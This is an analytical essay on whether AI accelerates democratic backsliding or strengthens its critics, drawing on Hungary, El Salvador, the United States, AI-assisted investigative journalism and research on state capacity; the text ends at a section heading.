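Leaks can reveal what a government never meant to publish. A leaker still has to get the documents out, and AI may help governments catch leakers. But once reporters have the documents, most of the work is sorting. They have to extract text from scans and recordings, remove duplicates, tag people and subjects, and search for ideas as well as exact words. They also have to hide details that could endanger someone and confirm what they find with other sources. AI can speed up nearly all of this work except the confirmation.

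The Associated Press used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents about Chinese surveillance technology, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI use*. Its investigation of U.S. companies that sold such technology to China won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting, the Daily Tribune reported in *Pulitzer Prize honors journalism arts excellence in 2026 awards* (2026). Eight winners and finalists disclosed using AI that year, mostly to search large sets of documents. The prize is evidence that the reporting was good, but it doesn't show how much of the reporting depended on AI.

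Congress ordered the release of the Epstein files by law, but they presented reporters with the same problem as a huge leak. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, counts more than 3.5 million documents, 180,000 images and 2,000 videos. Many files arrived out of order and with meaningless names like "EFTA00008716.pdf," according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In DOJ's Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal*. The government's search page was so poor that the BBC copied the files into its own database.

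The New York Times built an AI agent that answered reporters' questions about the files and cited the documents behind each answer. *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, an Online Journalism Awards entry, says the agent produced leads within minutes. Other tools searched the images and videos by what they showed. Beforehand, reporters listed about 30 names and the questions they most wanted to answer. They checked every finding against the original document.

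AI speeds up finding leads much more than proving them. The Times had a system that could scan every page of the release, but human review limited the pace, and after two weeks its staff had reviewed about 3% of the material. Confirming that a meeting mentioned in one email had happened could mean checking flight logs and other public records.

This makes the number of reporters very important, and AI may reduce it. In *Will AI break democracy or fix it?*, an excerpt from their book, Schneier and Sanders say that media companies are already replacing journalists with cheaper AI, especially in sports, fashion and business reporting. They expect some local papers to do the same with opinion columns. A newsroom that uses AI to operate with fewer people has no more capacity to investigate than it had before.

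Amateurs can supply some of the missing labour. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes how a Reddit user used AI to turn more than 8,100 files, released earlier by a congressional committee, into a database that anyone could search by person, organization, place or date. But one of the most consequential discoveries came from a BBC listener who searched the later release for initials, shortened names and places. She found an email suggesting that the former Prince Andrew had shared confidential documents with Epstein while he was a British trade envoy. Police later arrested him on suspicion of misconduct in public office. Her discovery seems to have depended more on patience and a good guess about what to search for than on advanced software.

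Errors are a serious danger in this kind of reporting. George Zornick, an editor at the Guardian, warned that AI could misread the context of a document and overstate someone's connection to Epstein, which could lead to a lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *A Trustworthy AI Assistant for Investigative Journalists* reports that in a 2025 BBC test of major AI models, more than half of the answers about news stories had significant problems, including invented quotations. Models have improved since, but one invented quotation can still discredit an investigation.

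Reporters have found some ways to limit the damage from AI errors. When ProPublica used AI to analyze science grants that a U.S. senator had labelled "woke," it told the model not to guess when unsure. Other reporters have the AI fill in a spreadsheet with the source beside each entry, a method described in Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026*. These precautions catch false leads better than missed ones. A reporter loses an hour checking a bad tip, but nobody notices when the software fails to find an important document.

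Human reviewers make mistakes too. The Justice Department admitted that it failed to remove details identifying victims from 0.1% of the Epstein pages it released. OPB calculated that this would be more than 3,000 pages.

### Helping oppositions to argue, sue and organize

Opposition groups need lawyers, researchers and translators they often cannot pay for. Takahiro Anno, a Japanese engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 as a little-known independent. An AI avatar of him answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream, and he came fifth out of 56 candidates. The next year he won a seat in the upper house of parliament after answering more than 20,000 questions in the same way. Sanders and Schneier give the avatar much of the credit for his result in Tokyo. His success may not be a good guide to how others would do, because he is an engineer and his campaign was a novelty,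 but no ordinary fringe candidate could have hired enough staff to answer so many questions.

AI might also make it easier to take a government to court. Brazil's courts have used AI since at least 2019 to sort cases, research the law and prepare routine orders, and in 2025 the supreme court's backlog fell to its lowest level in 33 years. Lawyers have adopted AI too, and the number of new cases has grown by nearly 40% in five years. Sanders and Schneier welcome this because they see lawsuits against the government as a vital form of civic participation. The figures do not show how much of the growth came from AI, or how many of the cases challenged an abuse of power. More lawsuits help only if judges are independent and have time to hear them.

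People have to understand a law before they can oppose it. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a handbook, summarizes contributor Sharoff's argument that people who know the right vocabulary have an advantage in public debate. Sharoff argues that AI could help everyone else by putting official language into plain words and turning their experiences into clear arguments, but warns that it may also give them biased or false information. German researchers raised the same concern about AI voting guides before the 2025 federal election. More than 150,000 people used one of these guides, Wahl.chat, in its first four months.

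Kenyan developers tried something similar in 2024, when they built chatbots to answer questions about an unpopular tax bill. President William Ruto abandoned the bill after mass protests in which demonstrators stormed parliament. It is hard to tell how much the chatbots contributed, since many Kenyans already knew the bill would raise their taxes.

Nepal's 2025 protests are weaker evidence that AI helps oppositions. After the prime minister resigned, protesters used Discord, a chat platform, to debate who should lead an interim government and to vote on the candidates. They could do this with ordinary messages and online polls. The protests show that easy communication helps an opposition, which was already true before modern AI.

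AI could do more for groups that want to propose their own laws. But Altman imagines an AI-run campaign for mass deportation in which opposing human rights groups struggle to be heard. By making drafting and organizing easier, AI helps whichever group uses it best, even if that group supports the leader.

### Checking images and exposing fakes

Open-source investigators establish facts from public material such as videos, satellite images and official records. Given a video of soldiers firing on a crowd, they look for the earliest copy, match the buildings to satellite images to find the place, and use shadows, weather or other recordings to work out the time. AI could search thousands of clips for relevant ones, translate signs and suggest possible locations, though an investigator would still have to confirm the match.

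In the clearest recent example of AI analyzing images on this scale, The New York Times investigated a company. It collected 525,000 images to study how Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, was flooding the social network X with sexualized fakes. Using one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexualized content, it found that at least 41% of the posts probably contained sexualized images of women. No small team could have sorted that many images by hand in a reasonable time. But estimating what half a million images contain is easier than proving that a single video is genuine, because a few mistakes hardly affect the total.

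AI also makes evidence easier to fabricate, and investigators then spend time checking the fakes. Kirsten Danis, an editor at the New York Times, told the Reuters Institute that false claims about the Epstein files ranged from lines taken out of context to "absolute AI-generated fakes." A reporter may need hours to disprove a fake email that someone can make in minutes. If fakes multiply faster than the tools for checking them improve, checking them could use up much of the labour that AI saves.

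Guardian reporters check suspicious screenshots by looking for the original document in the government's release. Bellingcat, an investigative group, hosts an online community of about 40,000 people and requires members discussing the released files to link every claim to a source. Both methods work only if there is an official copy to check against. A leak may have no official copy, so a government could plant a forgery among the real documents and then use it to discredit the rest.

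Checking also takes time that critics may not have, and even a thorough correction is little use after the vote. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of a liberal candidate discussing vote-rigging spread only days before the election. Altman says the recording may have affected the narrow result.

Fakes also give officials an excuse to dismiss real evidence. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was an AI fake. Reporters and members of the crowd had recorded the same scene from many angles, so the claim was easy to disprove. But only 8% of Californians in a 2025 survey were very confident that they could tell real content from fake online, as George and Klaus report in *AI and Democracy* (2026).

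Verifiers respond by looking for the original file, comparing independent recordings, and publishing their reasoning so that others can repeat it. This works well for a protest that hundreds of people have filmed, but much less well for a single recording of a closed meeting. An official can call that recording a fake, and verifiers may have nothing to compare it with.

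## The case that politics, not technology, sets the pace

Governments and newsrooms both gain from AI mainly because it lets the same number of people do more work. How much that affects the speed of erosion depends on what economists call the binding constraint, the factor that sets the pace of a process. The extra capacity matters a great deal if erosion is slow because the work takes a long time, but much less if a leader spends most of the process waiting for an election, for enough votes to change the constitution, or for a judge's term to end.

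On the third view, politics limits how fast democratic checks erode. The pace depends on how many seats the governing party holds, whether its members vote as they are told, whether judges and officials go along, and how long the party has until the next election. A leader with enough seats, cooperation and time can move quickly using ordinary tools, and extra labour from AI cannot replace those conditions. If the view is right, the fastest declines should follow changes in who holds power, and technology should explain little of their speed.

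### Two fast declines

Democracy in the United States declined more in 2025 than in any other year since 1789, when V-Dem's American data begin. Nord and colleagues report that the country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24%, from 0.75 to 0.57, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries.

The score for how far Congress constrains the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61. The equivalent score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem's experts now think Congress is unlikely to question or investigate illegal acts by the executive. Donald Trump signed 225 executive orders during the year, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) blames a largely unchecked president and both chambers of Congress following the party line.

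The Republicans' majorities were very small, which counts against the simplest version of the third view. Viktor Orbán had two-thirds of the Hungarian parliament but took more than four years to lower his country's score by as much. Trump was probably faster because he governed mostly by order. He needed little legislation from Congress as long as it did not stop him, and a disciplined party with a majority of a few seats can keep Congress from doing so.

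Trump's allies had also done much of the preparation before he took office. Project 2025, a plan from the Heritage Foundation and other conservative groups, set out hundreds of changes to the federal government. One tracker lists 320 objectives and counts about 52% as achieved by early 2026. A party in opposition has plenty of time to draft such plans, so faster drafting would not necessarily speed up what happens after the inauguration.

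AI did play some part in 2025. DOGE, the cost-cutting office that used a language model on federal employees' emails, also used ChatGPT when choosing which humanities grants to cancel. More than 300,000 employees left the government that year, but mostly through layoffs and resignation offers, which do not require AI. The chapter on the United States by Nord and colleagues does not mention AI at all. That is weak evidence by itself, because V-Dem measures the condition of democratic checks, not the tools governments use against them. The stronger evidence is that the biggest decline was in Congress, where members of the president's party chose not to act.

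The American figures should be read with some caution. In a commentary printed in the same volume, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticize the main report for "inflated language" and say it overstates some of its conclusions. But they agree that the American fall was the largest in a single year in the country's history. The 2025 score also includes no new assessment of elections, because V-Dem's experts assess them only in years when a country holds one.

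El Salvador is a cleaner test because its decline came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Nord and colleagues write that almost nothing except military coups compares with the fall in its score between 2019 and 2021. Nayib Bukele became president in June 2019 without a majority in the legislature. In February 2020 he entered the chamber with armed soldiers to demand approval for a security loan, but left without that approval.

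A year later, an election gave Bukele the control over the legislature that he had not gained with soldiers. On 28 February 2021, his party won 66.5% of the vote and 56 of the 84 seats, according to *Latin America Erupts*, a Journal of Democracy article on his rise. Fifty-six seats is exactly two-thirds, the share that El Salvador's constitution requires to remove supreme court judges. Bukele had been unable to control the court for almost two years, but the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the constitutional chamber on 1 May, the day it first sat.

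Many Salvadorans were willing to accept this. Oxford Political Review's *Back by Popular Demand* (2023) reports a 2021 survey in which more than half said that in difficult times a president would be justified in dissolving the legislature and governing without it. In Uruguay, Chile and Costa Rica, fewer than 20% agreed. Bukele was also a skilled user of social media, so technology may have helped him win the election, though by attracting voters rather than by doing the work of officials.

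### Hungary from one election to the next

Hungary's decline was slower and left a detailed record, so we can examine what had to happen before each step. In April 2010, Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68% of the seats in parliament. According to *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (2012), this allowed it to impose a new constitutional order. Fidesz won again in April 2014, under rules it had written.

| Date | Step | What it mainly had to wait for |
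|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | Fidesz wins two-thirds of parliament | The election date, and voters |
| July 2010 | Parliament gives the majority control of nominations to the Constitutional Court | Fidesz members' votes |
| November 2010 | Parliament stops the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws | Fidesz members' votes |
| December 2010 | A media law lets a new regulator fine news outlets | Fidesz members' votes, then labour to enforce it |
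| April 2011 | Parliament adopts a new constitution | Fidesz members' votes, and about two months of drafting |
| September 2011 | The Constitutional Court grows from 11 judges to 15 | Fidesz members' votes |
| December 2011 | An election law cuts parliament from 386 seats to 199 and redraws the districts | Fidesz members' votes, and labour to draw the map |
| January 2012 | The retirement age for judges falls from 70 to 62 | Fidesz members' votes, and the law's start date |
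| 2013 | Fidesz's appointees become a majority on the Constitutional Court | The end of other judges' terms |
| April 2014 | Fidesz wins 133 of 199 seats with about 45% of the vote | The election date, and voters |

Most of these steps needed little besides the consent of Fidesz's own members of parliament, and with it the government could act very fast. In late October 2010, the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay. About three weeks later, parliament removed most tax and budget laws from the court's jurisdiction.

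Fidesz's longest delays came from the calendar, and more staff would not have shortened them. Adding four judges to the Constitutional Court did not give the party's appointees a majority, so it had to wait for other judges to leave. It also had to wait until 2014 to use its election law.

Writing the constitution is the step where AI would seem most useful. Hungary is said to have drafted its constitution on an iPad, a story that comes from a blog post by József Szájer, the Fidesz politician in charge of the text. He wrote that the document was being written on "actually my iPad." Cult of Mac's *Hungarian Politician Drafts New Constitution On iPad* quotes the post, and MacTech's *Hungary drafted new constitution on an iPad* (2011) also traces the story to it. Within days, *Hungary's iPad Constitution* (Smith, 2011) called this one of the best-known facts about the process.

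Szájer, by his own account, wrote at least part of Hungary's constitution on an iPad. But he was not the only person involved, and the device made little difference to the timing. In *Conversations on the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (Ablonczy, 2012), a book of interviews with Szájer and his fellow drafter Gergely Gulyás, Gulyás recalls that parliament set up a committee on the constitution in June 2010. In February 2011, the governing parties put Szájer in charge of a team of three to prepare the text. Parliament adopted it on 18 April, ten months after setting up the committee, and it took effect on 1 January 2012. Szájer liked the iPad because he didn't have to wait minutes for it to start, as he did with an ordinary laptop.

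An AI system that wrote the whole text overnight would have saved Fidesz at most the two months between February and April 2011. Hungary's earlier attempt at a new constitution is even better evidence that writing was not the obstacle. Between 1994 and 1998, Socialists and Liberals governed together with more than two-thirds of the seats, but according to Ablonczy, their project failed because the two parties could not agree with each other. His book is sympathetic to Fidesz, and both drafters he interviewed had reasons to present the new constitution as overdue, but they had no obvious reason to invent the disagreement among their opponents.

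Fidesz later ran into the same limit. It won 133 seats in 2014, exactly the number needed for a two-thirds majority, and lost that majority in a by-election the following year. In November 2016, Orbán had been in power for six years and controlled most of the state, but a constitutional amendment he wanted still failed by two votes.

How quickly democratic checks are repaired also seems to depend on majorities. Péter Magyar's new government moved quickly in 2026 partly because it had a constitutional majority of its own. Jakab and Sonnevend (2013), in *Continuity with Deficiencies*, had warned that Orbán's constitution could produce a crisis whenever a government lacked one.

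Labour mattered more in taking over the media, because the new regulator needed staff to monitor outlets and build cases against them. But labour was not the only limit. Businessmen allied with the government carried out much of the later takeover by buying outlets, which required money and owners willing to sell.

### How much time faster work could save

A simple formula shows what follows if only part of the process depends on labour. Suppose that erosion would take T months without AI, that a share s of this time goes on work that more labour could speed up, and that AI makes that work k times faster. The rest of the time, which goes on waiting for dates or for other people's consent, stays the same. The new duration is then

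T′ = T[(1 − s) + s/k]

Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run when only part of its work can be split among many processors.

Here T is 48 months, the time between Hungary's two elections. The table gives the new duration in months for several values of s and k. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured s for a real country.

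| Share of time limited by labour (s) | Work twice as fast | Work ten times as fast | Work takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 42 | 37 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 36 | 26 | 24 |
| 0.83 | 28 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 26 | 9 | 5 |

If labour accounts for a quarter of the time in a four-year process, making that labour ten times faster shortens the process to about three years. If labour accounts for nine-tenths of the time, the same speed-up shortens it to about nine months. To shorten the process from four years to one, labour has to account for about 83% of the time.

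As the last column shows, with s at 0.25, AI that did all the work instantly would save only about one month more than AI that did it ten times as fast. No amount of speed could bring the total down to a year unless labour took up at least three-quarters of the time. So two people can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about whether it would let a leader capture a state in months, because they assume different values of s.

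For Hungary, s was probably low. Two months for the constitution and a generous ten for drafting the other laws, drawing the election map and setting up the media regulator add up to a year, a quarter of the whole period, which gives the figure of 37 months. But if erosion counts as complete only when the government wins an election under its own rules, even this estimate overstates the saving, because the government still had to wait for the vote.

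The apparent speed of state capture also depends on the end point chosen. Fidesz had passed its constitution, media law, election law and main restrictions on the Constitutional Court by the end of December 2011, 20 months after its election victory. Anyone who regards those laws as the capture of the state could say that it took Fidesz months rather than years, without help from AI.

### What the formula leaves out

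The formula treats erosion as a single line of tasks, each starting when the last one ends. Real governments do several things at once, so the longest chain of tasks sets the total time. Suppose that harassing the press takes 12 months, while gaining a court majority requires waiting 30 months for judges to retire. A government that does both at once needs 30 months, and it still needs 30 if AI cuts the press work to one month. The formula would add the two times together, so it gives a saving of 11 months.

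AI can also matter more than the formula suggests if it lets a government attack several institutions at once. A government with only one competent team might attack six institutions one after another, spending eight months on each. With enough AI labour, it could attack all six together and finish in eight months instead of 48, even if no single attack went faster. In the Hungarian record, however, most of the late steps had to wait for a date or a vacancy, not for a free team.

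A more serious problem is that the formula assumes AI can't affect consent. Fidesz won 263 of 386 seats in 2010, just five more than it needed for two-thirds, and Bukele's party won exactly the number it needed. With margins this small, a tool that moved a few votes in a few districts could determine whether a leader gets to rewrite the constitution. It would then save far more time than a tool that helped write it. AI might also make some consent unnecessary, if software did the work of officials who would otherwise have refused. Supporters of the third view can correctly reply that politics still sets the pace in these cases, but this concedes much of the argument, because the technology would be changing the politics.

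Leaders can also change their methods. The share of time that labour took in Hungary reflects what was practical for Orbán in 2010, when laws were easy to pass for a government with his majority and watching thousands of critics was expensive. A leader with plentiful AI and no such majority might leave the constitution alone and rely on tax audits, licence inspections and prosecutions under existing law. Those depend much more on labour, so s could be close to 0.9. Past timelines are therefore a better guide to how much AI would speed up Orbán's approach than to how long a different one would take. Officials and judges would still have to go along with it, however, and some might not.

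### The race with the courts

Saving a few weeks in a four-year term can also matter a great deal when a court is trying to stop something. Suppose an agency needs ten weeks to choose and cancel a set of contracts, and a judge needs four weeks to issue a temporary order against it. The order will arrive while most of the contracts are still in force. If AI helps the agency finish in three weeks, the order will come too late to stop the cancellations.

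The cancellation of American humanities grants in 2025 shows that a government can act months before a court rules. In April, DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities had already awarded, worth about $100 million. In a 2026 statement, the American Council of Learned Societies called this the largest mass termination in the agency's history. The council and two other scholarly groups sued in May 2025. That August, four months after the grants ended, a judge in a separate case called the cuts unlawful (Blair, 2025, *Federal judge sides with Oregon and federal councils*).

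The ruling in the scholars' case came on 7 May 2026, about a year after they sued and 13 months after the cuts. Judge Colleen McMahon found that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). She also found that DOGE had no authority to end the funding, PBS reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). The government had dissolved DOGE by then. Restoring a grant after 13 months can't give a small organization back the staff it had to dismiss or the year it lost.

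AI played a role in this case, but probably not a decisive one. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that DOGE staff described using ChatGPT and a list of keywords related to diversity programmes to choose the cuts. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 1,400 grants without AI would have taken about 350 hours, or roughly a week for nine people. The lawsuit took about a year, so the government would still easily have finished before the ruling.

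Using ChatGPT carelessly may have weakened the government's defence. McMahon found no evidence that DOGE's employees had meaningfully checked whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense, the Miami Herald reported. She held the government responsible for those reasons and wrote that it could not escape liability "by scapegoating ChatGPT."

AI would matter more where the government's task was much larger, such as reviewing millions of benefit claims or immigration files. An agency's review of files is mostly labour, so AI can shorten it a lot. A lawsuit consists largely of deadlines, hearings and time for each side to answer the other. Judges and lawyers with equally good AI would save less time, because a fair hearing requires some of that waiting.

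Courts can make up for this by freezing a policy before deciding whether it is lawful, but judges choose how often to do so. In 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that lower federal courts could not issue nationwide injunctions. It also paused many of their orders against Trump's policies, allowing the policies to continue. These decisions gave the administration more time than any software could have. Whether a government can act faster than the courts can stop it thus depends partly on how much the highest court wants to slow it down, as the third view would predict.

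A court can rule out a method as well as a single action. In July 2026, a federal judge barred the Trump administration from using a clause about agency priorities to cut billions of dollars in funding, as Casey (2026) reported in *Federal judge bars Trump administration from using obscure clause to make huge funding cuts*. If officials obey such a ruling, it no longer matters how quickly they could have used the clause. But a president can look for another legal basis. After the Supreme Court ruled against his tariffs in early 2026, Trump imposed a new 10% global tariff under a different provision, and his opponents had to start again. AI that could find and prepare the next legal argument within hours would make this tactic easier, but it would still fail if judges were willing to step in early and officials obeyed them.

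## What each side assumes about state capacity

In Hungary, Fidesz seems to have spent more time waiting for votes and vacancies than for staff. This may differ elsewhere, depending on how much a government can already do. The three views of AI rest on different assumptions about state capacity.

People who expect AI to speed up capture assume that leaders are short of officials who are both loyal and competent. A leader who dismisses an experienced tax inspector for refusing an order may have only an inexperienced supporter to put in the job. On this view, AI would do the job competently but without the independence to refuse. People who expect AI to help critics assume that newspapers, civic groups and opposition parties are even shorter of skilled labour than governments are. People who think politics determines how fast checks erode assume that a shortage of labour has rarely held leaders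 back. These assumptions are about particular countries as much as about AI, so each could be right somewhere.

### Deciding and carrying out

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. The Queen of Hearts in *Alice in Wonderland* has plenty of despotic power, since she can order anyone's head off, but she has trouble getting at people once they are out of her sight. Modern democracies have high infrastructural power and low despotic power. They can tax income at source and look up information about almost everyone, but their leaders cannot simply seize an opponent's property.

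Combining the two gives Mann's four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as modern democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial, such as Rome | Authoritarian, such as the Soviet Union |

Democratic erosion increases a leader's power to act without checks, in countries where the state is already good at carrying out its decisions. AI mostly improves that second ability, known as infrastructural power. It helps a government read more files and check more tax returns, but it doesn't give a president the authority to ignore a court.

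Infrastructural power can still lead to despotic power. Mann contrasts a state elite with the society outside it, but an elected leader also has to bargain with officials inside the state. If software did those officials' work, the leader would have one fewer group to bargain with. Mann also thought that growing infrastructural power makes despotic treatment of individuals and marginal groups more likely, even where the state remains weak against powerful groups. So a government with AI might be able to bully welfare claimants or small civic groups long before it could bully a large newspaper.

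Mann's history gives some support to people who think politics determines how fast democratic checks erode. Infrastructural power has grown over thousands of years with literacy, coinage, roads and the telegraph, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall trend. If better tools for carrying out decisions reliably freed rulers from the need for consent, the two should have grown together. Mann even suspected that despotism weakens infrastructural power, since neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

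He also found that states rarely keep a useful technique to themselves. Writing developed in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamia, where scribes recorded property and debts, and it later helped the first empires to govern. By about 1000 BC, simpler alphabets had made it available to traders and village priests, whose small states came to rival the empires. This is encouraging for people who expect AI to help critics, but writing took well over a thousand years to spread, and a leader may need an advantage for only one term in office. Techniques can also spread from companies to states. The Soviet state used methods of surveillance and accounting much like those Western companies had pioneered.

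### Whether capable states protect democracy

Political scientists disagree about whether a capable state is good for democracy. In *Pluralism by Default*, Way examined countries in the former Soviet Union and beyond where competitive politics appeared without a strong civil society or committed democratic leaders. He found that rulers often tolerated rivals because they lacked the organization to steal elections, censor the press or repress the opposition. Way did not think this was a good foundation for democracy, since the same weaknesses can prevent stable institutions from developing. But where rulers tolerate rivals because they can't suppress them, AI could end political competition by giving them that ability.

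Research on authoritarian elections supports part of this argument. Van Ham and Seim (2017) studied 460 elections in 110 authoritarian regimes between 1974 and 2012 and found that incumbents were less likely to lose power in stronger states. Seeberg (2019) argues in *How State Capacity Helps Autocrats Win Elections* that control over territory gives rulers reliable local agents who help produce large majorities. New Mandala, a website on Southeast Asian politics, cites Singapore as the classic case of a strong state in which elections do not threaten the government. Strong states in the region can use the courts or the security forces against opponents and can win support through economic growth.

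The long-run effect may be different. According to V-Dem's (2017) summary of van Ham and Seim's study, when an incumbent did lose, democracy was more likely to follow in a strong state. Andersson and Teorell (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword*, found a similar pattern in 47 autocracies between 1800 and 2012. Rulers of strong states stayed in office longer, but their regimes were more likely to become democracies. Andersson and Teorell suggest that rivals who cannot remove a strong ruler by force turn to supporting democracy peacefully instead.

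All these studies concern regimes that were already authoritarian. In democracies, a capable civil service seems to be a protection. Cornell and Lapuente (2014), in *Meritocratic administration and democratic stability*, explain this by how officials get their jobs. Where the governing party hands out government jobs, thousands of people lose their livelihoods if it loses an election. This gives the government a strong reason to hold on to office by any means, and the opposition a reason to act first. Where officials are hired on merit, losing an election is less dangerous for both sides.

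Andersen and Doucette (2020), in *State First*, used V-Dem data from 1789 to 2015 to test whether democracies survive longer when officials apply the law rigorously and impartially (bureaucratic quality) and when the state controls more of its territory. Their main analysis covers 119 countries and about 5,000 country-years. A model with both measures and additional controls covers 104 countries. In that model, a country at the top of the scale for bureaucratic quality at its first transition to democracy has a yearly risk of breakdown about 6 percentage points lower than a country at the bottom. Half that gap in quality would correspond to a difference of 3 points a year. This is a large effect, since a democracy with a 3% risk every year has about a one in four chance of breaking down within a decade. Territorial control made no reliable difference.

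A newer study, *State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience* (Kelemen and Knutsen, 2026), separates breakdowns led by the incumbent government from those led by outsiders, such as coups. It reports that merit-based hiring, impartiality, low corruption and predictable law enforcement reduce the risk of breakdown led by incumbents, but not by outsiders. Coercive capacity, which the study measures by territorial control and the size of the armed forces, does not reduce either risk.

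Elected leaders with capable administrations succeed less often in capturing the state, which is evidence against the view that a lack of skilled staff is the main obstacle. Davidson and colleagues have a good reply, which is that independent officials are the obstacle and AI would let leaders do without them. The data cannot settle the matter because they measure skill and impartiality together. Until now, a government that wanted skilled administration usually had to employ people capable of objecting. AI could provide the skill without those people, and the historical link between good administration and democratic survival might then no longer hold.

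The direction of causation is also in some doubt. Rutgers SPAA's *When Democracy Weakens, Fair Government Follows* describes a study of 85 countries from 1996 to 2022 in which weakening democratic institutions led to a less professional administration. Andersen and Doucette partly avoid this problem by measuring the bureaucracy in the year a country first became a democracy, before later erosion could have damaged it.

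### Why incompetent officials are hard to control

Poor administration wastes money and makes officials less obedient. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform*, modelled what happens when officials often fail to achieve what they intend. For example, an official might have to limit imports of some product, but have staff at the docks who let in far too much or far too little whatever the instructions. The official may face punishment for breaking the limit even after trying to enforce it, so trying offers little protection, and an official who dislikes the limit has less reason to try.

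Huber and McCarty, in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, give the mathematics. Policies lie along a line, and the official has a favourite point on it. When the expected penalty is fairly small compared with the possible errors, the furthest a law can move the official's action from that point is

D = p / (2qΩ)

Here Ω is the largest possible error in carrying out the action, p is the expected penalty for a result outside the law (the chance of detection times the harm to the official), and q is the chance that neither the president nor the legislature overrides the result. The official moves toward obeying the law until the policy loss from one more small step would equal the reduction in expected punishment. Each step reduces expected punishment by less when errors are large, so doubling Ω halves D.

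AI could reduce Ω by making fewer mistakes and increase p by catching more violations. Either change would let politicians get officials to act further from their own preferences without replacing any of them. This strengthens Rozenshtein's argument that a president could gain a lot of control by steering officials. But in the model, the orders are laws that a legislature has passed, and the legislature detects the violations. Better compliance would help a leader escape democratic checks only if the leader decided which orders counted and who got punished.

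The model also implies that politicians in weak states can have little to gain from reforming the bureaucracy or the courts, so both stay weak. Buying an AI system might help, because a minister could improve one office without rebuilding the whole civil service. The minister would still need someone to act on the system's findings.

Some leaders may not want a capable state. In Gultasli's interview *State Erosion Is Faster Than State Building and Harder to Reverse*, the political scientist Andrés Mejía Acosta argues that populist governments deliberately weaken state institutions as a way of governing. Such leaders have less use for AI that improves administration, though AI could make it easier to dismiss officials while keeping basic services running. Other leaders promise a stronger state. *Why Strongmen Win in Weak States* (Foa 2021) notes that Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines, Vladimir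 Putin in Russia and Narendra Modi in India all drew support by promising to restore public order and state authority. Such leaders would have both a reason to buy AI and a popular justification for it.

### Too much state or too little

So far the danger discussed has been a government that becomes too strong. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a state that dominates society (the despotic Leviathan) and one too weak to protect anyone's rights (the absent Leviathan). In their account, countries stay in the corridor only if the state and society grow stronger together.

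In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. They consider AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. Such AI could watch every camera feed continuously and make it easy to punish offences that police now ignore. Their example is a Tesla self-driving system that had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police usually overlook this, but the U.S. road safety regulator had Tesla recall the software in 2022. Enforcing the rule as strictly against human drivers would seem draconian.

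On the other side, people and companies could use AI to hide from the state behind complicated financial structures or invented identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also produce more activity than any government agency could follow. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between governments trying to see what society is doing and people trying to hide.

Hammond had described the weak-state outcome in more detail in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). In his scenario, AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and regulators can enforce only a small fraction of their rules. People turn to private arbitration, private security and private schools. He cites New York City as a small-scale precedent. Taxis' share of trips there fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years as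 ride-sharing apps took over, and private platforms replaced a public commission as the main regulator. He imagines a world of police states, failed states and a few open societies with strong digital governments by the 2040s. He acknowledges that the scenario is speculation and attaches no probabilities to it.

A weak state would not necessarily be safer for democratic checks, because courts, auditors and electoral commissions are parts of the state and would weaken too. The private actors that became more capable than the government might also be unelected AI companies rather than newspapers, so evidence that AI helps private groups keep up with the state is only partial evidence that it helps the state's critics.

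The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, whose work the Foundation for American Innovation series describes, studied the spread of railways and the telegraph in the United States between 1817 and 1905. The federal bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to monitor distant agents more easily. Small organizations built on personal trust had an advantage when monitoring was hard, and a modern bureaucracy replaced them partly because it became easier. AI might help countries that still run on patronage make the same change, but it could also let a leader check the loyalty of officials who were once partly protected by distance.

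### How quickly governments can absorb AI

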